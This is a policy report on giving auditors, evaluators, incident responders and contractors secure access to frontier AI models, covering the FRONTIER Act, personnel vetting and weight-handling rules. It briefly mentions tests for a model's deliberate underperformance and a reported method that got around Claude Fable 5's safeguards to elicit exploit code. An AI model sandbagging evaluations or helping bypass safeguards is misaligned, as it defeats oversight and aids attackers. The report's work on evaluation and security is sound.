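The most detailed attempt to rate the risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British think tank RUSI that drew on 39 experts. It rates the ability to change a model's weights as the most dangerous form of access overall, because someone could insert a backdoor that affected every later user. A developer can avoid most of that danger by letting evaluators fine-tune only a separate test copy. The report rates access to evaluation results as high risk for accidental exposure, and as low or medium for the other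 risks it scored. The ratings are expert judgements, partly about attacks that nobody has yet seen, and Google funded the work.

Time also limits what an assessor can find. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Assessors can find obvious problems in so little time, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones.

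### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has separate access rules for two kinds of assessor. Compliance auditors check whether a large developer follows its own framework. Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) judge whether a very large developer's framework and practices are good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and compares the auditor to a professor checking that an essay answers the question, and the IVO to one with the harder job of judging the argument.

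Both kinds of assessor must get timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A developer may impose security protocols on a compliance auditor to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can restrict "note-taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises.

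Protocols for an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". This clause does not mention cybersecurity, national security or public safety, and it gives no examples of permitted restrictions.

Weights and training methods are normally trade secrets, so a developer could keep them on its premises under either rule. But suppose an unreleased model from Larkfield finds a serious flaw in another company's email software. A description of the flaw would help attackers, but it is hardly Larkfield's trade secret. Larkfield could cite public safety to forbid a compliance auditor from copying the description, but to stop an IVO from copying it, Larkfield would have to argue that it was confidential business information.

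That argument might succeed, because the phrase is broad. However, courts usually presume that Congress acted deliberately when it included words in one section and left them out of another, so an IVO could argue that security alone was not a permitted ground. The omission may be a drafting mistake. Congress could fix it by adding the three missing grounds to the IVO clause and keeping the narrow tailoring requirement.

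The text also provides no quick way to settle disputes over whether a protocol is narrow enough. An IVO can refer a violation to the Attorney General, and a developer that wrongly withholds access could owe up to $1 million a day. But IVOs must report at least every six months, so a lawsuit could easily outlast the assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends independent mediation for such disputes.

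An IVO's report must describe any material limit on its access. A compliance auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, but the text doesn't expressly require the auditor to say what the developer withheld. The duty to disclose limits should apply to both, because readers cannot judge a clean report without knowing what the assessor couldn't examine.

Record-keeping rules create different problems for IVOs and compliance auditors. An IVO must keep its unredacted report and the supporting materials for at least five years, so a developer could not ban copying completely. After a few years, one IVO could hold sensitive records from several developers. A compliance auditor might have no notes and be unable to defend its conclusions if challenged. Auditors of American public companies, by contrast, must keep their working papers for seven years. One solution would be a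 sealed archive on the developer's premises that the assessor and the regulator could open but the developer could not alter.

An IVO may hire specialist subcontractors for part of an assessment. A subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the IVO and must meet every obligation that applies to its work, including confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules. The IVO remains fully responsible. This rule is stronger than an ordinary flow-down clause because the subcontractor's duties come from the Act as well as from its contract. The rule covers only companies that perform part of the assessment, so a cloud service that stores the IVO's notes is probably not covered. The Act has no equivalent rule for a compliance auditor's subcontractors.

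The Act would do little to make IVOs guard what they receive. An applicant for a licence must describe its methods, its staff's qualifications and its subcontractors, but the Act does not expressly require it to describe its own security. The Commerce Department could add that requirement in its rules. It could also revoke the licence of an IVO that broke its obligations, which probably include confidentiality. However, the civil penalties in this part of the Act apply only to developers.

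A licensed IVO would also be immune from most claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. Read broadly, that immunity could cover claims by victims of an attack made possible by the IVO's own leak. Congress presumably wants to protect assessors who make honest misjudgements, and it could do so while leaving IVOs liable for careless storage.

### Ways to inspect a model without taking a copy

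The simplest control is to give each assessor a personal login that opens only the models and files needed for the job and expires on a set date. Hurel and colleagues found that stolen credentials and access that no one remembered to revoke make almost every other risk worse. Automatic expiry ends forgotten access, but the assessor also needs a hardware security key in case someone steals the password during the test.

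To share documents with assessors, developers can use secure rooms on their own premises or lend out monitored laptops. Brundage and colleagues also point to the "clean teams" used in company mergers, whose members see the other company's confidential records but stay out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An evaluator with several clients could use clean teams too, since its staff may otherwise unintentionally carry ideas from one developer to another.

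Structured queries let an assessor study a model's internal calculations without receiving its weights. For example, the assessor might write a small program that looks for signs of deliberate underperformance. The developer runs it on 500 test questions and returns a score for each. But the assessor has to trust that the developer used the right model. It helps to check that the tested model matches the released one, and Brundage and colleagues include this check in their second level of audit.

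Evaluators have secrets too. SecureBio keeps some test questions entirely private and gives developers only summary scores, so that they cannot train a model to pass particular tests. A secure enclave, like those that cloud hosts can run, could protect both sides by taking in the weights and the questions and releasing only agreed results. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If the enclave is in the developer's own building, the developer could physically attack it, so it would protect the weights more reliably than the questions.

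Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise documents too sensitive to share. This seems less useful in a dispute, because the auditor would need to trust whoever configured the AI.

### Careless assessors and reluctant developers

Developers have good reason to worry about evaluators' security. Evaluators are often small, work for several developers and ask for the same material a thief would want. If the law demanded strong protection from Larkfield but almost none from its evaluators, an intruder would target the evaluators instead. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that existing safeguards can probably manage the risk. There is little public evidence either way, because companies rarely disclose such incidents.

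Evaluators complain that developers use security to avoid scrutiny. A 2025 UK government paper quoted by Hurel and colleagues found that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need", partly because of developers' concerns about security and commercial secrets. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers considerable room to decline. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that there is no agreed definition of "sufficient" access. Without one, an evaluator would find it hard to prove that it received too little.

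A regulator could ask of each restriction which leak it prevents and whether a less intrusive control would work as well. A ban on taking home transcripts of a model's dangerous answers easily passes this test. Refusing to show an auditor any incident reports probably fails it, because the auditor could read them in a secure room. Cutting an evaluation from 20 days to five saves the developer staff time and helps it meet a release date but adds little security, so the developer should not be able to justify the cut on security grounds.

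If a developer still refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may when a company withholds records. The auditor could decline to confirm the developer's claim and explain why, without having to assume the worst. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from wider access, but drawing adverse inferences is well established in accounting.

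Strict security rules could also leave the work to a few large firms. King expects the FRONTIER Act to attract new assessors, including former AI engineers and insurance experts, who would compete on quality. That is less likely if each needs an expensive secure facility before its first contract. The Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of IVOs and barriers to entry, but some small firms might give up before the first report.

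### Penetration testers and incident responders

A penetration test is planned weeks ahead, so the tester can follow the ordinary rules. Larkfield can also place a file of random numbers, the same size as the real weights, where the tester will look for them. If the tester copies the file out of the network, Larkfield has found a serious weakness without exposing its model. The tester should write the report on Larkfield's own computers and lose access on the last day of the engagement.

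An incident responder may need to examine dozens of machines within hours, before anyone knows which ones the intruder reached. The FRONTIER Act would require Larkfield to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of having enough facts to believe it had happened. It has no special rule for responders, and needs none, since it does not require approval to hire one. A stricter law that licensed holders or required approval before access would need an emergency exception, such as:

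> A developer that reasonably believes an intruder has reached its weights, or systems that protect them, may without prior approval give an incident responder the access needed to stop and investigate the intrusion. A senior officer must record the time, the reason, the responder and the systems concerned, and notify the regulator within 24 hours. Access ends after 72 hours unless the officer renews it in writing, and after 14 days unless the regulator agrees to extend it. The responder's duties of confidentiality and reporting apply from the start. Within 30 days of finishing, the responder must list every copy it made and return, destroy or seal each one.

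If Larkfield discovered a break-in at 10 a.m. on a Saturday and called a responder immediately, it would have until 10 a.m. on Sunday to tell the regulator and until 10 a.m. on Tuesday to decide whether to renew the responder's access. The exception would remove only the wait for approval. The final list is meant to reveal copies like the disk images that Larkfield's last responder kept. For servers that hold weights, the responder should work on site and save disk images only to encrypted drives that Larkfield keeps.

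Developers might misuse the exception for routine work, so it requires a written reason and notice to the regulator. An intruder might also pose as a responder. Larkfield can reduce this risk by signing contracts with two response firms in advance and confirming any call through a number it already has. Hurel and colleagues say developers and evaluators still need to work out joint procedures for security breaches, so a law should not assume these procedures already exist.

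### A ten-person evaluator

Suppose Larkfield asks Fenwick, a hypothetical evaluator with ten staff, to spend 20 business days testing whether an unreleased model can help with cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a basic audit lasting several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000. Fenwick charges $450,000, the middle of that range, and spends most of it on salaries and computing.

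| Control | Who provides it | Could Fenwick afford it? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts that expire, with hardware keys | Larkfield | Yes |
| Monitored laptops for four testers | Larkfield | Yes, as a loan |
| Secure room for reading documents | Larkfield | Yes, apart from travel and lost time |
| Written security rules and staff training | Fenwick | Yes, at perhaps $20,000 |
| Separate teams for each client | Fenwick | Only partly, with ten people |
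| Outside certification like that for defence contractors | Fenwick | No |
| A secure data centre that can run the model | Fenwick | No |

The US Small Business Administration estimated that a small defence contractor needing outside certification would face costs of $593,800, about 132% of Fenwick's fee. Fenwick could spread that cost over several contracts only if it won them. A data centre would cost far more, and Fenwick still could not protect weights from a foreign intelligence service. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts even the leading developers at about SL3, a security level not designed to stop attacks by states.

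Fenwick should therefore never receive the weights. Its four testers query the less-guarded model from Larkfield's laptops, and the transcripts stay on Larkfield's systems. To see whether retraining would make the model more dangerous, Fenwick sends Larkfield training examples, and Larkfield fine-tunes a test copy on them for the testers to query.

Fenwick also has to protect its tests from Larkfield. Larkfield can see the questions as they arrive, so the contract forbids Larkfield from training on them. The testers keep the marking guide on a separate Fenwick computer to keep the solutions off Larkfield's network. They read each answer on Larkfield's laptop and write down only a score, so that dangerous answers stay off Fenwick's network.

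At the end, Fenwick might report that it found no sign the model could reliably carry out new kinds of cyberattack. It could not rule out skills that need more elaborate testing, or show that Larkfield had concealed nothing. Fenwick should state those limits and let Larkfield remove genuine secrets from the public version, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio follows the same rule.

Fenwick holds no weights, so a light duty to keep what it learns confidential and report any loss should be enough. If an IVO hired Fenwick under the FRONTIER Act, Fenwick would take on the IVO's obligations for its part of the work, but the IVO could supply the laptops and store the records. For tests that need access to the model's internal calculations, a regulator should require Larkfield to run Fenwick's programs on Larkfield's machines. Otherwise, only firms with a secure data centre could do the work.

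## Vetting the people who get access

Larkfield can keep its weights off Fenwick's computers, but it still has to decide which of Fenwick's ten employees may use the laptops it lends them. People who argue about such decisions often confuse four different things.

A security clearance is a government finding that a person may receive classified information. A trustworthiness determination is a lighter check for access to sensitive unclassified material, and the employer often carries it out under government rules. A nationality rule restricts access based on citizenship or immigration status, regardless of the person's conduct. A need-to-know rule lets someone see protected material only if a specific task requires it.

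Suppose one of Fenwick's testers is a Canadian with a clean record and excellent references. She would probably pass a trustworthiness check, but she would fail a rule limited to US citizens and ordinarily couldn't get a US clearance. An American colleague has a Top Secret clearance from an earlier job, but the clearance doesn't give him a reason to read about Larkfield's training methods. Both testers need the unreleased model for only 20 business days.

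Developers already share sensitive information with their own staff on a need-to-know basis. In July 2025, Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was limiting how many employees could see sensitive work such as new algorithms, a practice the company calls "information tenting".

### Why clearances suit unclassified work badly

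A federal agency, or a contractor already approved for classified work, must sponsor anyone seeking an American security clearance and show that the job requires access to classified information. Model weights are unclassified, so guarding them does not qualify a cloud engineer for sponsorship. Some people at AI companies do have clearances, because their employers have defence contracts or because the government wants to brief them on classified threats.

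Applicants for a US security clearance complete a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview people who know the applicant. An official then weighs the results under 13 headings, which include foreign influence, financial problems and past handling of protected information. Applicants must normally be US citizens, though agencies occasionally give a foreigner limited access for a particular project.

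In 2004 Congress set a target of 60 days, on average, for the fastest 90% of security clearance cases. Top Secret cases were taking about eight months in early 2025. The wait may be shorter now, because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most of the investigations, has been reducing its backlog. The agency charges several hundred dollars for a Secret-level investigation and more than $5,000 for a Top Secret one.

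The fees would not be a serious obstacle for AI. Oliver Habryka's highest estimate was that 3,000 people had access to the machines at Anthropic's cloud hosts. Investigating all of them at $5,500 each would cost $16.5 million, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. The delay is a bigger problem, because a developer might replace a model before newly hired engineers had permission to work on it.

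If the government refuses a clearance to a defence contractor's employee, it must give written reasons, and the employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Courts rarely add to these protections. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outsiders should generally not second-guess the decision. An engineer who loses a clearance today can still find unclassified work, but if every frontier developer and host required one, a refusal could end the engineer's career in the field.

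Congress could authorise the same kind of investigation for unclassified AI work without calling it a clearance. It would then have to decide whether to keep the citizenship requirement.

### The lighter check for Safeguards Information

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses a lighter procedure for Safeguards Information. Suppose a plant hires a consultant to redesign its alarm system:

1. The plant confirms that the consultant needs the protected drawings for the job.
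2. The consultant gives fingerprints, which the plant sends through the NRC to the FBI.
3. The FBI returns any criminal record.
4. The plant checks the consultant's identity, work history, education and references.
5. The plant decides whether the consultant is "trustworthy and reliable", the test in the regulation that FindLaw reproduces.

The government therefore searches its files, but the employer makes the judgement. The regulation has no citizenship requirement. It exempts some people, including members of Congress, state governors and police officers, from the FBI and background checks because of their occupations, but they still have to show a need to know.

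Before the plant makes a final decision, the consultant can see the criminal record and has at least ten days to start correcting any mistakes. The plant may not refuse access solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or dismissal, and may not use the record to discriminate by national origin. These protections mostly concern the accuracy of the record. If the record is correct but the plant still judges the consultant unreliable, the rule does not appear to provide an independent appeal.

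Disputes over need to know get more attention in NRC hearings, where a local group opposing a licence might ask for protected documents. Whoever wrote the documents, or the NRC's staff, decides whether the group needs them, and the hearing's presiding officer settles any disagreement.

Larkfield could not copy the whole procedure today. Employers have no general right to search the FBI's files, and the nuclear industry can do so only because the Atomic Energy Act provides for it. An AI law would need a similar provision. It would also need to account for things a criminal record doesn't show, such as large debts or a secret second job.

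### Checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens

Workers at American laboratories registered to hold dangerous pathogens need a security risk assessment before they can have access to the pathogens. The laboratory submits the worker's details, and the FBI checks the worker's form and fingerprints against its databases. It looks for facts that Congress has made disqualifying, such as a conviction for a serious crime, illegal drug use, or suspected links to terrorism or a foreign intelligence service. The health or agriculture department then approves or refuses access. An approval lasts up to three years, and a refused worker can ask for a review.

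The list's nationality rule excludes only citizens of countries that the United States designates as state sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, and it exempts permanent US residents. China is not designated, so a Chinese microbiologist can pass.

| | Security clearance | Safeguards Information | Dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the check | Agency or cleared contractor | Employer or other holder | Registered laboratory |
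| Who decides | Government | Usually the employer | Government |
| Basis for the decision | Judgement under 13 headings | Criminal record and background | Mostly a fixed list |
| Nationality | US citizens, with rare exceptions | No restriction | A few countries excluded |
| Challenge | Hearing, with little help from courts | Correction of the record | Review by the department |

A fixed list is quick to apply and gives officials little room for prejudice, but it misses anything Congress did not think to include. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the case. A panel of psychiatrists later found that his medical history should have kept him from getting a clearance. A 2012 rule change also requires laboratories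 with the most dangerous agents to assess workers' suitability themselves and keep monitoring them.

### Deemed exports

Export law relies much more on nationality. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law treats it as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The rule covers only "foreign persons", which excludes US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum.

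Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used technology control plans to deal with this rule for decades. A plan specifies who may have access to which technology, and covers screening, training and security. Some work still needs a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might reach people who shouldn't have it. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work until the licence arrives. There are exceptions for some technology and for citizens of partner countries, but none as broad for Chinese citizens.

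AI models complicate these plans because they can produce controlled information on request. A log of opened files would not show that a foreign tester had asked an unreleased model for details of a missile part, so Just Security recommends recording what people ask internal models and how the models answer. Now that classification 4E091 is gone, no general export classification covers frontier weights as such, so for most AI staff the question is whether a particular output or document falls under another control.

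### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. The method made Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

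On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the requirement covered its own foreign employees and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts.

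The letter's licence requirement covered every foreign person in the world, from a hospital in Toronto to a Chinese intelligence agency. The letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to use these grounds for such a broad requirement.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. For several days, those employees could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the safer version remained unavailable to everyone.

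The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Its letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also expressly ended the licence requirement for deemed exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

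The eventual remedy was a new filter that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the nationality rule was weak regardless, because an American could have used the bypass as easily as a foreigner.

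In the government's defence, it had a new report of a possible danger and few other legal powers to act quickly. That supports giving a regulator the power to suspend a faulty release for everyone, but it does little to justify shutting out Anthropic's foreign engineers, whom the company could have identified from its employment records with a little more time.

The episode also led Anthropic to change its privacy policy. HSF Kramer, a law firm, noted that the policy now allows the company to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it can obey such an order. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting access to advanced models. They warned that unpredictable cut-offs could drive customers to Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

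### The government's offer to help with vetting

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed a week before the letter, tells the defence and energy secretaries and the heads of US intelligence to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, alongside threat intelligence and better security at data centres. The memorandum doesn't require companies to accept help or agencies to offer help with vetting.

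The 120 days ended on 3 October, and no agency appears to have publicly described a vetting service since. The accord that AI executives signed with the president in late September does not seem to provide for one either. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers of controls and audits, none of which concerns background checks on staff.

Government help could matter because employers can learn so little about applicants on their own. A company can confirm that an applicant attended a certain university, but it cannot ordinarily find out that a foreign intelligence service has contacted him. California law also requires an employer that pays a firm for an investigative report on an applicant to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the applicant request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which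 works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the California procedures for a small set of AI jobs. But an engineer could lose a job because of a mistake in the secret information, such as confusion with someone of the same name. A fair version would give the applicant an unclassified summary of the reasons and let an independent reviewer see the whole file.

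### Disagreement over foreign staff

Jason Ross Arnold's proposals for military-grade security include clearances for people who work on high-risk models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also called in 2024 for clearances and extreme vetting at AI laboratories. The reasoning is that a foreign intelligence service can recruit or coerce an insider, and only a government has the means to notice. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, argues in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a spy can also learn what a company is working on, and with whom, without stealing a model.

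A citizenship requirement would exclude a large part of the workforce. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. At NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38% of authors had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These figures overstate how many people a nationality rule would affect, since some of these researchers have become US citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. But even a rule that affected a third of these researchers would cause laboratories to lose people who are very hard to replace.

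The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argues that excluding people by nationality is "strategic self-harm" because it sends talent elsewhere and speeds up China's own research. China actively recruits such people. The institute accepts tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas.

Another objection is that vetting can lead to discrimination. The South China Morning Post reported growing fear among Chinese academics in the United States during Trump's first term, after universities removed some Chinese-American professors for allegedly failing to disclose ties to China. The Justice Department's China Initiative ran from 2018 to 2022, and several of its cases against academics collapsed. Employers can also break the law by being too cautious. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that its export-control checks had discriminated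 against permanent residents and other non-citizens with a right to work.

Vetting also gives employers more power over their staff. An engineer on a work visa already depends on her employer to stay in the country, and an employer that could also declare her untrustworthy might use that threat to silence complaints. The NRC's case against Numanco for discriminating against a technician shows that contractors' workers need protection too. An AI law should let workers appeal to someone outside the company and forbid treating a safety complaint as evidence of unreliability.

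Just Security takes a middle position, in which checks depend on the harm a person could do and nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. For most employees, a laboratory would check only their immigration status and government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also answer questions about travel, business interests and continuing contacts with certain countries. The few who could move weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with continued checks afterwards. Still, rules on military technology set a policy of denying licences for Chinese citizens, so a laboratory may have to keep them away from tests designed to produce weapons information.

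### How well vetting catches insiders

Two recent cases show the limits of checks at hiring. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as an engineer in 2019. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, prosecutors alleged that he began taking files about three years later and uploaded more than 500 over roughly a year, while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. He founded one of them. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets in January 2026. Even a perfect background check in 2019 could hardly have found a company he started years later, but regular questions about travel and outside work might have caught him in a lie.

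The second case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a recording device behind a television in a conference room used by executives. Prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that officials have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved. His lawyer disputes the public account of him and has urged people not to draw conclusions from his nationality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

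The deemed-export rule would not have applied to this engineer, whatever the court decides, because permanent residents are not "foreign persons". He had also worked at Meta for five years, which would have reassured most employers. Prosecutors say he was not authorised to enter the room. If they are right, better physical security might have done more to keep him out than more thorough vetting.

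Broader evidence also gives only partial support to nationality rules. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, counted 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. About 60% were foreign-born, far above the foreign-born share of the population, but a rule against foreigners would have missed the nearly 40% born in the United States. The count depends on whom investigators chose to pursue.

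Clearance checks have missed many famous insiders, including Edward Snowden, who copied many secret documents in 2013 while working for a contractor. Some investigations were also poor. The Justice Department alleged that USIS, then the largest private firm doing background checks for the government, had submitted at least 665,000 incomplete cases between 2008 and 2012. These failures do not prove that clearances are useless, because nobody can count the spies who were deterred by the questionnaire or turned away by investigators.

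Any screening for spies is difficult because spies are rare. In 2003 the National Research Council studied the polygraph, or lie detector, using a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. Even with generous assumptions about accuracy, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. A more lenient test would flag about 40 people in total but miss eight of the spies.

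The arithmetic for background checks is similar to that for polygraphs. Suppose 1,000 people can reach Larkfield's weights and one of them intends to steal a copy. A check that catches 60% of would-be thieves and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else would turn away about 50 innocent people and still have a 40% chance of missing the thief. If Larkfield instead limited access to the 100 people who needed it, there would be only a 10% chance that the thief was among them. Vetting those 100 people would reduce the chance that the thief had access to 4% and wrongly reject about five people.

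The numbers are invented, and a determined thief would try to get one of the 100 jobs. Still, they suggest that need to know should come before vetting. A rule for third-party holders could then set checks by access:

| Access | Check | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents only | Identity, references and government lists | Employer |
| An unreleased or less-guarded model | Also an FBI records check and questions about foreign ties and outside work | Employer, under government rules |
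| Readable weights, or control of the systems that protect them | Also finances and intelligence records, with regular updates | Government, with an independent appeal |

The table has no separate nationality rule. Export law would still apply to controlled material, and officials could consider a person's actual ties to a foreign government.

### Contractors' staff

Most of these arrangements assume that people stay in their jobs for a while. If Larkfield's labelling firm had 200 positions and its workers stayed six months on average, about 400 people would pass through in a year. A one-month check would take up a sixth of the average worker's stay, and an eight-month clearance would arrive after most workers had left. Larkfield would do better to keep unreleased models away from most of these workers and vet a small, stable group for the work that requires them.

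Vetting also fails if people share accounts, because the check applies to a named person. A busy contractor may let a new worker use an absent colleague's login. Badges can be shared too. Prosecutors said Ding had another employee scan his badge three times to make it seem that he was at work. Giving each person a hardware key helps, and Larkfield could require a fingerprint to unlock it. These measures don't stop an authorised person from letting friends use a model, as someone at an evaluation contractor reportedly helped to do with Mythos Preview.

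**Staff abroad.** An FBI search mostly covers American records, so it reveals little about a labeller in Nairobi or a support engineer in Dublin. Police certificates vary in quality, and some countries limit what an employer may ask. Supervision from the United States can also fail. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Americans with clearances, called "digital escorts", entered the commands for them but often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft soon said it would stop using engineers in China for this work. A host that cannot vet its overseas staff properly should design its systems so that those staff can repair a machine without being able to read the weights on it.

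**One check can serve several employers.** A penetration tester might work for five developers in a year, and five separate investigations would waste time without revealing much more than one. Other industries avoid this repetition. American nuclear plants hire many temporary workers when they shut down a reactor for refuelling, and they share vetting records so that each plant doesn't have to start again. A scientist with approval to handle dangerous pathogens can ask the government to confirm it to another registered laboratory. American dock workers and truck drivers carry a federal port credential that lasts five years and remains valid when they change employers.

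A portable check would also make workers less dependent on one company's opinion. But a mistaken refusal would affect them at every employer, so a proper appeal matters more when the check is portable. The regulator should keep the result and its expiry date, and show employers only whether the person currently qualifies. Each developer would still decide whether the person needed access, and would close the account when the job ended. Incident responders would benefit most, because they could pass the check before anyone needed them and start work on the day of a break-in.

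## Setting handling rules, inspecting holders and responding to breaches

A vetted engineer can still leave a copy of the weights on an unencrypted drive. Legislators therefore also need rules for how holders handle protected material, someone to check that holders follow them, and a procedure for responding to breaches. The rules should be much stricter for a company that holds weights than for one that holds a few confidential memos.

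### RAND's controls for SL3

RAND (2024) advised developers to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights and set up programmes to detect insider threats. Developers had not widely adopted any of its priority measures at the time, though RAND thought all of them feasible within a year. It described its security levels as guidelines and warned against using them as legal requirements.

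RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) is closer to something an inspector could use. It sets out 262 controls, or safeguards, adapted from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack methods that the researchers consider highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. An organisation should be able to introduce the controls in stages over six to 12 months.

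The NIST catalogue deals with suppliers in several places, and four of its controls match problems at Larkfield.

| NIST control | What it requires | Problem at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| External personnel security (PS-7) | Suppliers report promptly when staff with access leave or change jobs | Four of the evaluation firm's accounts belonged to people who had left |
| External system services (SA-9) | Outside services meet the customer's security rules and accept monitoring; an optional addition leaves encryption keys with the customer | Cloud B could bypass the rules of its own key service |
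| Supply chain controls (SR-3) | An optional addition makes contractors pass their controls on to subcontractors | The labelling firm used a staffing agency that Larkfield had no contract with |
| Notification agreements (SR-8) | Suppliers agree to report compromises | A supplier might keep quiet about a break-in |

A regulator that adopts an SL3 standard for hosts should make sure it includes all four, along with the optional additions. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* describes similar advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its foreign partners, who tell customers to identify subcontractors and write audit rights into contracts.

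RAND's estimate of six to 12 months may be optimistic. Defence contractors had several years to meet 110 requirements, and auditors still found gaps. Large cloud companies should find compliance easier. FedRAMP, the approval programme for federal cloud services, draws on the same NIST catalogue as those requirements, and its Moderate baseline has more than 300 controls. A host with that approval would mostly need to add protections specific to weights. Even full compliance would leave the weights exposed to the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities to defend against them.

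### Handling rules in three tiers

Most outside parties need far fewer than 262 controls. A law could set separate handling rules for weights, documents, and access to restricted models (those that are unreleased or have fewer safeguards than the public version).

| | Weights | Access to a restricted model | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | A serial number for each copy, entered in a register | A notice at login and on any saved answers | A label on every page, with the sender and an expiry date |
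| Storage | Encrypted, on systems that meet SL3 | Answers stay on the developer's systems | Approved work accounts with multifactor login |
| Logging | Every reading, copy and release of a key, in logs that administrators cannot alter | Every session, by named user | A list of recipients |
| Copying | Only with the developer's written approval | Only scores and agreed findings leave | Only for colleagues who need the document |
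| Return | All drives and keys when the work ends | Accounts, laptops and hardware keys on the last day | Within 30 days of the end of the work |
| Destruction | Destroy the keys, erase the disks, and have a named officer sign for each copy | Delete any answers the holder kept | Delete, but seal anything the law requires the holder to keep |

A company that can administer the systems around the weights belongs in the first tier even if it has no copy of them. This rule would cover Larkfield's sign-in supplier unless Larkfield added a second approval that the supplier did not control. A host that stores only an encrypted copy, without the key, could follow lighter rules.

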